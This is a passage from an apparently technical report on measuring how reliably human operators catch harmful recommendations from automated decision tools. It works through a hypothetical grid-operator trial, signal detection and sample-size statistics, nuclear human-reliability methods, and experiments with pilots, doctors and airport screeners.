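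Mosier doesn't say how many pilots had false memories, so these experiments show that false memories occur but not how often. That is enough reason for the power company not to score "noticed" from an interview. If an operator says after the run that line 14 was at 70%, the testers can check the simulator's record, which may show 97%. The wrong answer is still useful because it suggests that the operator assumed a normal value instead of reading the display.

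FDA guidance similarly allows interviews to supplement observation but not to replace it, because users sometimes make several errors without noticing any of them. Interviews are better at finding causes. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, three participants make the same mistake with an infusion device and say in interviews that the options on the screen confused them. Two others found the same screen confusing but made no mistake.

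Self-reported attitudes can also be useful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, so careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

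### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker records where an operator looks and when, which helps separate operators who never saw a reading from those who saw it and did nothing. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used one on 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulated flight. At one point the researchers put the autopilot into a mode that would hold the aircraft at its cruising height instead of starting the descent as planned. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four pilots had the right mode in place by the time the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the wrong mode on the display but did nothing.

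A more prominent display might have helped the seven who apparently never looked. It probably wouldn't have helped the nine, who may not have registered the mode or may not have known what it would do. The researchers therefore also asked the pilots how each mode behaves. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain the failure.

For the grid test, the most useful measurements are the time of the operator's first look at line 14 after the failure began and the longest gap between looks. The share of time spent on each display is less useful, because an operator could look at line 14 for 10% of an hour without looking at it during the ten minutes that mattered.

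Eye tracking can overstate or understate what a pilot has noticed. Pilots' minds wander while their eyes stay on the instruments, and a pilot working out a complicated radio instruction may not take in the display in front of them. People can also pick up movement at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it. Mumaw and Billman think the right control action may be the best evidence of awareness, because a pilot who takes it has probably completed all the earlier steps.

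Some researchers hope to use eye movements to tell when an operator is drifting out of the loop. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 volunteers, none of them described as pilots, to supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers had to judge each significant change the autopilot made, which came after a wait of 8 to 92 seconds. After longer waits they responded more slowly, moved their eyes less and looked at each spot for slightly longer. Their accuracy, about 90% overall, showed no credible change. As the session went on they blinked more often and for longer, which the researchers attribute to declining vigilance.

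These are averages over many responses. Predictions of whether a single response would be fast or slow, based on eye movements in the six seconds before each change, were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far too unreliable to judge whether one operator was paying attention in one run.

### Separating good judgement from readiness to reject

An operator who rejects every recommendation will stop every harmful one without having to tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell them apart from the general readiness to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people who oversee AI. In their terms, sensitivity is the ability to detect errors, and response bias is the tendency to report an error given some evidence of one.

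In the usual model, the operator forms an impression of how wrong each recommendation looks. Harmful recommendations look worse on average than sound ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The model assumes that both sets follow bell curves of the same width. The operator rejects any recommendation that looks worse than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

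Suppose that over several later sessions an operator sees 200 recommendations, 20 of them harmful. The operator rejects 14 of the 20 harmful ones and 18 of the 180 sound ones. The hit rate H is 14/20 = 0.70, and the false-alarm rate F is 18/180 = 0.10. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.10) about −1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.81 (from unrounded values)

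c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ [0.52 − 1.28] ≈ 0.38

A d′ of zero would mean the operator couldn't tell harmful recommendations from sound ones at all. The positive c means the operator leans towards accepting them. The table compares this operator with three others.

| Operator | Rejects harmful | Rejects sound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Equally good judge, readier to reject | 82% | 18% | 1.81 | 0 |
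| Equally good judge, more reluctant | 56% | 5% | 1.81 | 0.74 |
| Better judge | 82% | 10% | 2.20 | 0.18 |

Two of these operators catch 82% of the harmful recommendations, but one of them does it by rejecting nearly twice as many sound ones as the other. If the company tells its operators to be more suspicious, they will probably reject more sound recommendations too. To improve their judgment, the company has to give them information that distinguishes bad recommendations from sound ones, such as a display that compares the substation's figures.

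The reluctant operator meets the company's criterion of accepting 95% of sound recommendations, but catches only slightly more than half of the harmful ones. The operator in the example accepts only 90% of the sound ones and would need better judgement to meet both criteria.

With only 20 harmful recommendations, these figures are rough. Rejecting 14 of the 20 is compatible with a true hit rate from about 46% to 88%, and that uncertainty alone would put d′ between 1.2 and 2.5. An operator who rejects all 20 has no finite d′, so analysts usually add half a rejection and half an acceptance to each set of counts. The company also cannot calculate d′ for one person's first failure, since there is only one, so the measure describes operators who have already seen the tool fail several times.

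### When harmful advice is rare

In that example, one recommendation in ten was harmful. In service the share might be one in 1,000. If the operator's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, then out of 100,000 recommendations:

- 100 are harmful, and the operator rejects 70 of them;
- 99,900 are sound, and the operator rejects 9,990 of them.

Only 70 of the 10,060 rejections in service, or about 0.7%, are justified, compared with 14 of 32, or 44%, in the test. For half the rejections in service to be justified, the operator could reject no more than about one in 1,400 sound recommendations. At the same hit rate, that requires a d′ of about 3.7.

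The operator rejects about 143 sound recommendations for each harmful one stopped. If each needless rejection takes five minutes of extra checking, preventing one overload takes about 12 hours of work. That could be worthwhile, unless rejecting sound advice often leaves a line overloaded.

The larger problem is that the operator may not keep rejecting at the same rate. At 20 recommendations a day they would reject two sound ones daily, and almost every time it would turn out that the tool had been right. Most people would start to trust it more. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that someone weighing the costs would settle on:

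c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − s) / (s × k)]

Let s be the share of recommendations that are harmful, and k be how many times worse it is to miss a harmful recommendation than to reject a sound one. In the test, where s = 0.1, the operator's c of 0.38 is the best choice if k is about 4.5. If s falls to 0.001 and k stays the same, the best c rises to about 3.0. The operator then catches only 2% of the harmful recommendations, despite being just as able to tell them from sound ones. At the same s, an operator who considered a miss 1,000 times worse than rejecting a sound recommendation would set c near zero and catch 82%.

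Real operators are unlikely to follow the formula so closely, and there is little direct evidence on how the rarity of failures affects detection. Gawron cites an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people detected a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. Ficarella and colleagues found slower responses after longer waits, but their longest wait was 90 seconds. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had seen 5 correct diagnoses and those who had seen 20. None of these experiments came close to testing one failure in 1,000 recommendations over months of work. The company should still expect operators to miss a larger share of failures in service than in a test full of them, so the test result is probably too high by an unknown amount.

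### What 30 operators can establish

If 24 of 30 operators succeed, the best single estimate of the success rate is 80%, but another 30 operators would probably give a different number. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, a group of 30 would have 24 or more successes only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the top, a group of 30 would have 24 or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time.

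The company wanted a rate of 90%, which is inside the interval. A workforce that stopped 90% of failures would still produce 24 or fewer successes in about 7% of trials, so the result is evidence against the company's claim but doesn't refute it.

Meeting the company's criterion of 27 successes out of 30 also wouldn't show with any confidence that the operators' true success rate is at least 90%. It would make 90% a reasonable estimate, but the interval for exactly 27 successes runs from about 73% to 98%. Operators with a true rate of 90% would miss the criterion about 35% of the time.

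To show that, the company needs a stricter test. Let m be the miss rate, 1 − p. If the operators' results are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If the true miss rate is 10%, one operator succeeds with probability 0.9, two both succeed with probability 0.81, and 29 all succeed with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. So if all 29 operators succeed, either the miss rate is below 10% or something with less than a 5% chance has happened. Statisticians would then say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. With 28 operators the chance is 5.2%, slightly too high to support that claim.

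For any other miss rate m, the company solves (1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n, the number of operators, and rounds up. If it allows one miss, it has to test more operators.

| To show with 95% confidence that misses are below | Operators needed with no misses | Operators needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If no trial has a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate, m, is about 3/n after n trials, a shortcut called the "rule of three". Taking logarithms of (1 − m)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n. After 30 successes in 30 trials, the miss rate could be as high as about 10%, and after 300 in 300, about 1%.

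Good operators will often fail a trial that allows no misses. If their true miss rate is 5%, the chance that all 29 succeed is only 23%, so the company would have a more than 75% chance of rejecting an arrangement that meets its target. It can lower that risk by testing more people and allowing a few misses. With 76 operators, it can allow up to three misses and still show a miss rate below 10%. Operators who miss 5% of failures would then pass almost half the time.

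A company with 70 operators can't do this, let alone find 299 people for the 1% target. If it needs misses to be that rare, it will have to make the tool less dangerous, for example by adding an interlock that blocks any action that would overload a line.

### The rules of 20 drivers and 15 users

Some industries use much smaller samples. Carmakers commonly test 20 people to find out whether drivers can control a vehicle when an assistance system malfunctions, and treat the situation as controllable if all 20 cope. If m is the miss rate, setting (1 − m)²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives m ≈ 0.14. So even when all 20 drivers succeed, the miss rate could still be up to about 14%, or one driver in seven.

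That may be acceptable for a rare fault that seldom causes injury. It wouldn't support the power company's claim of 90%, because operators who stop only 86% of failures have a 5% chance of a perfect score. The rule can also be severe, since drivers who cope 95% of the time would get a perfect score in only 36% of trials.

The FDA's figure of 15 people for each major user group serves a different purpose. It draws on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software and then looked at how many of its known problems smaller samples would have found. Samples of 15 found 97% of the problems on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average only to 99%.

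The same arithmetic shows how likely a test with 15 people is to reveal a problem. If a problem affects a fraction q of users, the chance that at least one of the 15 runs into it is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁵. This is about 96% for a problem that affects one user in five, but only 14% for one that affects one user in 100. The FDA cautions that such formulas assume a fixed, known chance of encountering each problem, whereas real users differ in ability and experience. It calls 15 a practical minimum and says that the purpose of the test is not to measure how often an error occurs. Fifteen successes in 15 would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 18%.

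Manufacturers are supposed to investigate each error and change the design if the error could cause serious harm. A presentation on the FDA's reasoning, published by the National Academies, estimates that a statistically powered study like a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of people. It suggests that a study of 45 to 90 people, questioned extensively, has a decent chance of revealing critical errors.

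The power company can use its 30 runs both to find problems to fix and to estimate how often operators miss. If one operator sends the command to the wrong breaker because two breakers have similar names, the company should rename one of them, even if the other 29 runs succeed. It can't count the renaming as evidence that the miss rate is below some percentage.

### Which results count as independent

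All these calculations assume that one operator's result doesn't affect another's. Two people working side by side break this assumption, because one can alert the other to a problem or reassure them that there isn't one. If 30 operators take the test in pairs, the company has 15 results. If all 15 pairs succeed, the miss rate could still be as high as 18%, compared with 10% if 30 operators had all succeeded separately.

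A company that relies on pairs of operators should also test pairs, because it can't work out how they will perform from individuals' results. If each operator misses 20% of failures, both will miss 4% only if they check independently, which they may not do. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone on the flying task. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, and may have left the monitoring to the first. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and experts as well as novices.

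In the same experiment, telling students about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with the usual training. It had no effect on omission errors, and a prompt to "verify" each instruction affected neither type. A company that changes its training between two groups of operators therefore can't pool their results, because the groups may have different miss rates.

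Repeated tests of the same person aren't independent either, which affects the 180 results that the 30 operators produce in the later sessions. If ρ is the correlation between two results from the same operator, and each operator provides k results, the 180 are worth roughly

180 / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With k = 6 and ρ = 0.3, that is 180/2.5 = 72. If operators were perfectly consistent, so that ρ = 1, the 180 results would be worth no more than 30.

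### Results hold only for the failures tested

The miss rate can also differ greatly between failures that seem similar. In the 1968 experiment that Gawron describes, Vreuls and colleagues gave pilots three kinds of autopilot failure on the final approach to landing. When the autopilot stopped responding, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures, or 18%. When it made the aircraft drift by a quarter degree per second, they missed 5 of 216, or 2%. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect the unresponsive autopilot and 7.2 seconds to detect the drift. The drift was easier to notice because it changed the aircraft's motion.

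Pooling the two kinds of failure gives a miss rate of 10%, but only because the researchers staged equal numbers of each. If nine in ten failures in service were dead autopilots, pilots would miss about 16% of all failures, and if nine in ten were drifts, they would miss about 4%. A company that had staged only drifts would have reported a miss rate of 2%, when the rate for dead autopilots was about 18%.

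Later simulator studies found similar differences in response times. Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots, who took 1 to 5 seconds to respond to a sudden roll and 13 to 263 seconds to respond to an attitude indicator that slowly drifted. A ten-minute budget might cover all of these times, but a one-minute budget would cover the full range only for the sudden roll.

If the grid tool's operators succeeded in all 30 trials with a misjudged pattern of flows, those results would not establish an upper limit on how often they miss a stuck meter. The company therefore needs a separate miss rate for each type of failure.

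## Estimating operator error without a simulator trial

The power company would soon run out of operators if it ran a separate trial for every type of failure. It has 70 operators, each can meet a first failure only once, and there may be a hundred candidate failures. For failures it never stages, the company can still estimate the miss rate on paper. Nuclear engineers have done this for decades using human reliability analysis, because a plant's risk assessment needs a probability that the crew will mishandle an accident that almost never happens.

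### How analysts build the estimate

The analyst first defines the failure as strictly as a test claim, then breaks the task into parts. Most methods separate at least diagnosis from action. The analyst gives each part a base probability, the rate at which people fail at that kind of task in ordinary conditions, and raises or lowers it for the conditions of the case, such as time pressure or a bad display. These conditions are called performance-shaping factors. If the scenario contains several chances to fail, the analyst also allows for dependence, since someone who has just made one mistake may be more likely to make the next.

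Some methods rely on expert judgment instead of multiplying factors. Analysts write detailed stories of how a crew could go wrong, and experts judge how likely each story is.

SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, is among the simplest of the multiplying kind. The NRC has issued step-by-step guidance on it for its own risk analysts. The 2005 manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, sets the base probability at 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. It has eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (which includes the displays), fitness for duty, and work processes. The estimate is

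P(miss) = 0.01 × (diagnosis multipliers) + 0.001 × (action multipliers)

### An estimate for the grid operator

Take the failure in the company's claim, in which the tool recommends opening the wrong line during the evening peak and gives no warning.

Sending the command takes one minute of the operator's 10, which leaves nine for noticing, diagnosing and deciding. The company planned on seven for those steps, so the time is enough but not generous, and the multiplier for available time is 1. SPAR-H lowers the diagnosis estimate for spare time only when more than 30 minutes are available, so the reduction can't apply to any grid operator with a 10-minute budget.

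Stress is normal during diagnosis (× 1) because the operator doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. By the time they act, a line is close to disconnecting, so stress is "high", which doubles the action estimate (× 2).

An analyst could reasonably rate the complexity of this diagnosis as "highly complex" (× 5), because the rising flow could have a harmless cause and the tool's advice is misleading.

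The other five factors stay at 1. The estimated error probability is then 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 for diagnosis and 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 for action. The total is 0.052, or about one miss in 19 attempts.

In the simulator, 6 of the 30 operators (20%) missed. If the true rate were the estimated 5.2%, six or more of 30 operators would miss only about 0.4% of the time, so the estimate is almost certainly too low for this failure.

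The analyst could have got a very different result by entering the bad advice under another factor. The ergonomics factor has a level for missing or misleading indications, with a multiplier of 50. A wrong recommendation could fit that level because it appears on the operator's screen and misleads. But the screen is working properly, since it shows exactly what the tool computed, so the bad advice could instead belong under complexity, where the multiplier can't exceed 5. The manual was written with gauges and alarms in mind, and either reading is defensible.

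| How the analyst treats the wrong advice | Calculation | Miss rate | Expected misses in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a highly complex diagnosis | 0.01 × 5 + 0.002 | 5.2% | 1.6 |
| As a poor display | 0.01 × 10 + 0.002 | 10.2% | 3.1 |
| As a misleading display | 0.01 × 50 + 0.002 | 50.2% | 15.1 |
| *Simulator result* | | *20%* | *6 observed* |

Changing one judgement can change the estimate almost tenfold. The simulator result rules out the first and last rows fairly firmly and is consistent with the middle one. An analyst who had already seen the trial would be tempted to choose "poor display" and report that the method works, so the company should get the estimate in writing before the first run.

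Using both headings at once would count the same problem twice. It would also give 0.01 × 5 × 50 = 2.5, which isn't a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors. If N is the base probability and M the product of the multipliers, the corrected value is

NM / [N(M − 1) + 1]

With a third factor of 2, M is 500 and the diagnosis estimate is 5/5.99, or about 0.83. The correction keeps the estimate below 1 but does not remove the double counting.

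### Allowing for dependence

Suppose a supervisor checks the network five minutes after the recommendation appears and, working alone, would miss the problem 5% of the time. If the operator and supervisor erred independently, both would miss it in 0.052 × 0.05, or 0.26%, of cases. SPAR-H takes its treatment of dependence from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which replaces the second person's error probability, P, with a larger one.

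| Dependence | Second miss, given the first | With P = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 5% |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 19% |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 53% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

With high dependence, both people miss the problem in 2.7% of cases, ten times the rate if their errors were independent. Analysts choose the level of dependence by asking whether the same crew is involved, in the same place, at about the same time, and whether new cues have appeared.

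### How predictions compared with real crews

For a long time, hardly anybody checked estimates of operator error against how people actually performed. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the NRC in 2014, reports the first major check. Fourteen licensed crews worked through four accidents in a full-scale simulator of a pressurised-water reactor at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible crew failures. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who scored the crews hadn't seen the predictions.

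Crews faced two kinds of accident, each in an ordinary and a harder version. In one, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. The harder version also disabled the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak, and 7 of the 14 crews failed. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start an emergency method of cooling the reactor before the generators boiled dry. In the harder version, two of the three level gauges were faulty and hid the signal to begin.

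Seven of the ten crews analysed in that last scenario started too late. Trends that could have exposed the bad gauges were on display, but the crews were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water. Two of the other three crews started in time only because they had let the reactor pressure climb until it triggered a different rule. Only one crew had worked out that the gauges were wrong. This scenario is the closest in the study to the grid's stuck meter, and its failure rate of 7 in 10 is much worse than 6 misses in 30.

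As a group, the analysts got the broad pattern right. They rated the harder water-loss scenario as more dangerous than the ordinary one, and most put the chance of failing the harder scenario's first task above 10%. Their combined predictions also ranked the four hardest failures in the tube accidents in the same order as the difficulty crews had with them.

Individual predictions were much less reliable. Even excluding the highest and lowest for each failure, they differed by up to a factor of 100 in the tube accidents and by a factor of ten or slightly more in the water-loss accidents. Many predictions were too low for the hardest tasks. One team predicted a 2.5% chance of failure for a task that every crew failed, and another predicted 2% for the burst tube without radiation readings, where half the crews failed. Both teams had assumed that a crew following written procedures had nothing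 left to diagnose. An analyst would make the same mistake on the grid by treating "accept or reject" as a routine step.

Nearly all the predictions for the easier tasks were consistent with the results, but almost any plausible prediction would have been. When none of 14 crews fails, the NRC's 90% range for the true failure rate runs from 0.01% to 13%, so two predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand can both fall within it.

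The study could check the rules for dependence in only one place, and there they made most analysts' estimates too pessimistic. Most analysts had assumed that one failure makes the next more likely, but all seven crews that missed the first deadline in the harder water-loss accident still started the cooling before the reactor core was damaged. By then the situation had changed and the crews had new information. A grid operator who misses the rising flow at three minutes may likewise get a second chance when an overload alarm sounds at eight minutes, unless the alarm relies on the same stuck meter.

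### Disagreement between users of the same method

Two of the Halden teams used SPAR-H, but they classified the misleading gauges differently, and that choice changes the grid estimate. Analysts from the NRC entered the gauges under complexity, while the team from Idaho National Laboratory entered them under ergonomics. The study's assessors thought the NRC team had followed the manual correctly, as far as they could judge, and that the manual's wording seemed to fit the Idaho team's choice directly. The assessors asked for clearer guidance.

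The teams also differed on whether there was a diagnosis to analyse. For most of the tasks the NRC team counted only an action, which has a starting error probability of 0.001, instead of the 0.01 used for a diagnosis. Its estimates for the hardest tasks were too low, unlike the Idaho team's. For the same grid operator with the same 10 minutes, an analyst who made both of the NRC team's choices would estimate an error probability of 0.001 × 2 × 5, or 1%. Another analyst using the same manual, who counted a diagnosis and called the display misleading, would estimate 50%.

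A single pair of teams can't show how common such disagreements are, so a follow-up study had several teams apply each method, to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) summarises the follow-up, and *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account. It was smaller than the Halden study and used crews at an American plant's simulator. It also examined plant visits as a way for analysts to collect information. The comparisons between teams showed that analysts apply parts of the methods differently, so choosing a method and following its manual doesn't determine the estimate.

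### The NRC's newer method

The NRC developed the IDHEAS methods partly in response to the Halden results. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the framework. The same three wrote IDHEAS-ECA, the version for assessing particular events, a year later.

The analyst considers five functions, from detection to teamwork, rather than SPAR-H's one diagnosis and one action, and 20 influencing factors rather than eight. One factor is whether the information people receive is complete and reliable, which makes it clearer than in SPAR-H where to account for wrong advice.

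IDHEAS also takes time out of the list of multipliers. The analyst estimates the chance P_c that the operator makes a mistake, and separately the chance P_t that an operator who makes no mistake still runs out of time. Then

P(miss) = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Suppose error-free responses on the grid follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 minutes and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. About 16% of them will take longer than 10 minutes. If P_c is 5%, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.84, or 20%. The match with the simulator is a coincidence, because the numbers here are invented. With a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, the total would be 14%. But the calculation shows that ordinary variation in speed could cause most of the misses, which the SPAR-H estimate does not show because it scores the time as adequate. A company that knows its operators' response times from other exercises can use them in this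 formula.

### Whether to use these methods with a learned tool

The strongest reason to use these methods is that they make analysts write down what they would otherwise assume. An analyst who sets the display multiplier at 1 has stated that the tool's wrong advice will not mislead anyone, and a colleague can dispute that. Boeing's analysts assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure. If they had been required to enter a value for misleading indications, they might have argued about the stick shaker and the false airspeed alerts. They might also have entered a 1, since the methods require an entry but do not ensure that it is right.

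The written analysis can be more useful than the estimated error probability. At Halden, teams that described how a crew might go wrong often anticipated what crews then did, although their probabilities were no more accurate than anyone else's. The power company's testers can use a sentence such as "the operator checks line 14, sees a normal reading from the stuck meter, and accepts" to stage a test next month.

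The base values come from other kinds of work, so they may not apply here. SPAR-H gives every diagnosis the same base error probability of 0.01, whether a crew is reading gauges or a grid operator is reviewing an answer from a tool that has been right for a year. The grid operator has to doubt the answer, and people may not fail at this at the same rate as they fail to interpret readings. None of the eight factors covers how persuasive the advice is or, except perhaps through training, whether the operator has seen the tool fail before. Reichenbach and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice much less often the second time. The NRC acknowledges that, with a few exceptions, the methods it compared had been developed and tested without experiments, even for nuclear crews.

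This objection seems decisive against using a paper estimate as the value of p in the company's claim. It has less force against using one to choose which failures to stage, because that requires only a rough ranking by difficulty, which the Halden analysts produced fairly well as a group. The company should therefore have three or four people make the estimate separately. A failure deserves a trial if they all rate it as dangerous, or if their estimates range from 1% to 50%, since such disagreement means nobody knows what operators will do.

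A low estimate of operator error is not a good reason to skip a trial. Analysts often use simple methods to screen tasks first because they expect the estimates to err on the high side, but no method at Halden gave consistently high estimates. The same method could give one of the highest estimates for one task and one of the lowest for another.

Once the company has run a trial, it can replace the borrowed base value with its own. Suppose operators missed 20% of wrong advice in a trial at the evening peak, and the company wants to estimate the miss rate for the same failure at four in the morning. SPAR-H multiplies by 5 when fatigue has degraded an operator's fitness. Multiplying 20% by 5 would give 100%, so the company uses the correction formula, which gives 1/1.8, or 56%, with N = 0.2 and M = 5. The multiplier is still borrowed and the formula was not designed for this use, so the true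 figure could easily be 30% or 70%. Any of these rates would be high enough to justify testing the night shift next.

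## What tests of people working with automated advice have found

In the power company's simulator, 6 of 30 operators failed to stop a harmful recommendation. Researchers have run comparable experiments with doctors, airport screeners and nuclear crews. The company can use the results to judge whether a 20% miss rate is unusual and which remedies tend to work. None of these experiments tested grid operators, and most staged far more failures than a working tool would produce, so the comparison is rough.

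### Doctors using software that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people (11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand to make it less reliable over time. The recommendations were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

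Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the software would have done alone, so they must have rejected some correct advice. In later blocks they did better than the software, but worse than people who worked without it.

Each recording had only two possible answers, so in the last block, where all the advice was wrong, participants were right exactly when they rejected it. Their 58% accuracy is therefore also the share of wrong recommendations they rejected. That is the closest figure in the study to the power company's p, and it is well below the 80% in the grid simulator. Anyone who realised that the system was always wrong in that block could have scored ten out of ten by choosing the opposite answer.

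Few participants seem to have noticed that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. People can evidently reject more than half of a system's bad recommendations without noticing that the system is broken. Rejecting a bad recommendation protects one patient, but somebody has to notice the decline before anyone will switch the system off. The power company's claim covers only individual recommendations. If the company also expects operators to report that the tool is getting worse, it needs a separate claim and a trial long enough for that to happen.

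The experiment also tested a popular remedy. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. This is meant to get people to use the advice to check their own judgement instead of starting from the advice. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the people who judged first did worse in the last block, getting 52% right compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

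The accuracy of the participants' initial answers didn't fall significantly over the four blocks, so they were still hearing the sounds about as well as before. They went wrong afterward, when they changed correct answers to incorrect ones. The steady accuracy of the initial answers also makes it unlikely that tiredness or harder recordings caused the decline, which would otherwise be possible because every participant went through the blocks in the same order.

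Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants' confidence in their own initial answers fell before their trust in the system did. This was reasonable, given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, the system is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the doctor is right in 3.2% of cases (0.80 × 0.04), and only the system is right in 19.2% (0.20 × 0.96). The doctor is therefore right in only one of every seven such disagreements, and should usually defer to the system.

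By the same arithmetic, the initial judgements may be more useful for monitoring the system. This doctor should disagree with it about 22% of the time while it is 96% accurate, and 80% of the time if it is always wrong. A doctor who defers to the system in each case may never notice the change, but software that counts the disagreements would detect it within a few dozen cases. The power company could have operators choose an action before seeing the tool's recommendation in a sample of cases, and track the disagreement rate across the whole staff. Nobody tested this in the heart-sound experiment, and it would detect only a lasting decline, because a single harmful recommendation would hardly change the count.

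The experiment was short and artificial. Participants had no other information about the patient, and reliability fell much faster and further than it would in many real malfunctions. But a steep decline should have been easier to notice than a gradual one, so this difference gives little reason to expect people to do better in practice.

### When people can see how their decisions turn out

In the heart-sound experiment, participants had to recognise bad advice from the recordings. Operators might do better if they could see the result of each decision. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people, recruited through an online survey platform, who said they worked as doctors.

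In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient the doctor decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

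The drug was also useless in the second experiment, with 118 other doctors. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether they received it or not. At the end of each experiment, the doctors rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each type of patient. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
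|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

Doctors who followed the labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare the two types of patient among only the treated or only the untreated. In the second experiment, the average doctor left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them recover, so there was plenty of evidence that the drug did nothing.

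Grid operators get even less feedback to learn from. An operator who accepts nearly every recommendation sees what happens after accepting, but not what would have happened otherwise. If a line stays within its limit, the recommendation may have been good, or it may have made no difference. The company can calculate what the flows would have been if the operator had done nothing, and show them alongside the actual flows at the end of the shift.

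Following the label may have been sensible, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept this but argue that the doctors' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries they saw. The second experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show how much of the belief in a useless drug came from the AI, because people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. But the gap of about 20 points between the two types of patient is hard to explain except by the labels.

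The doctors in the first experiment also reported how reliable they thought the classification had been and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often they gave the drug. A company that used a questionnaire about trust to find its most vulnerable operators might well pick the wrong people.

### Alarms that point to the wrong place

Advice about one danger can also make people miss a different one. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport. The screeners had 15 seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a cabin bag contained a bomb, a gun or a knife. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive, but it could not detect guns or knives.

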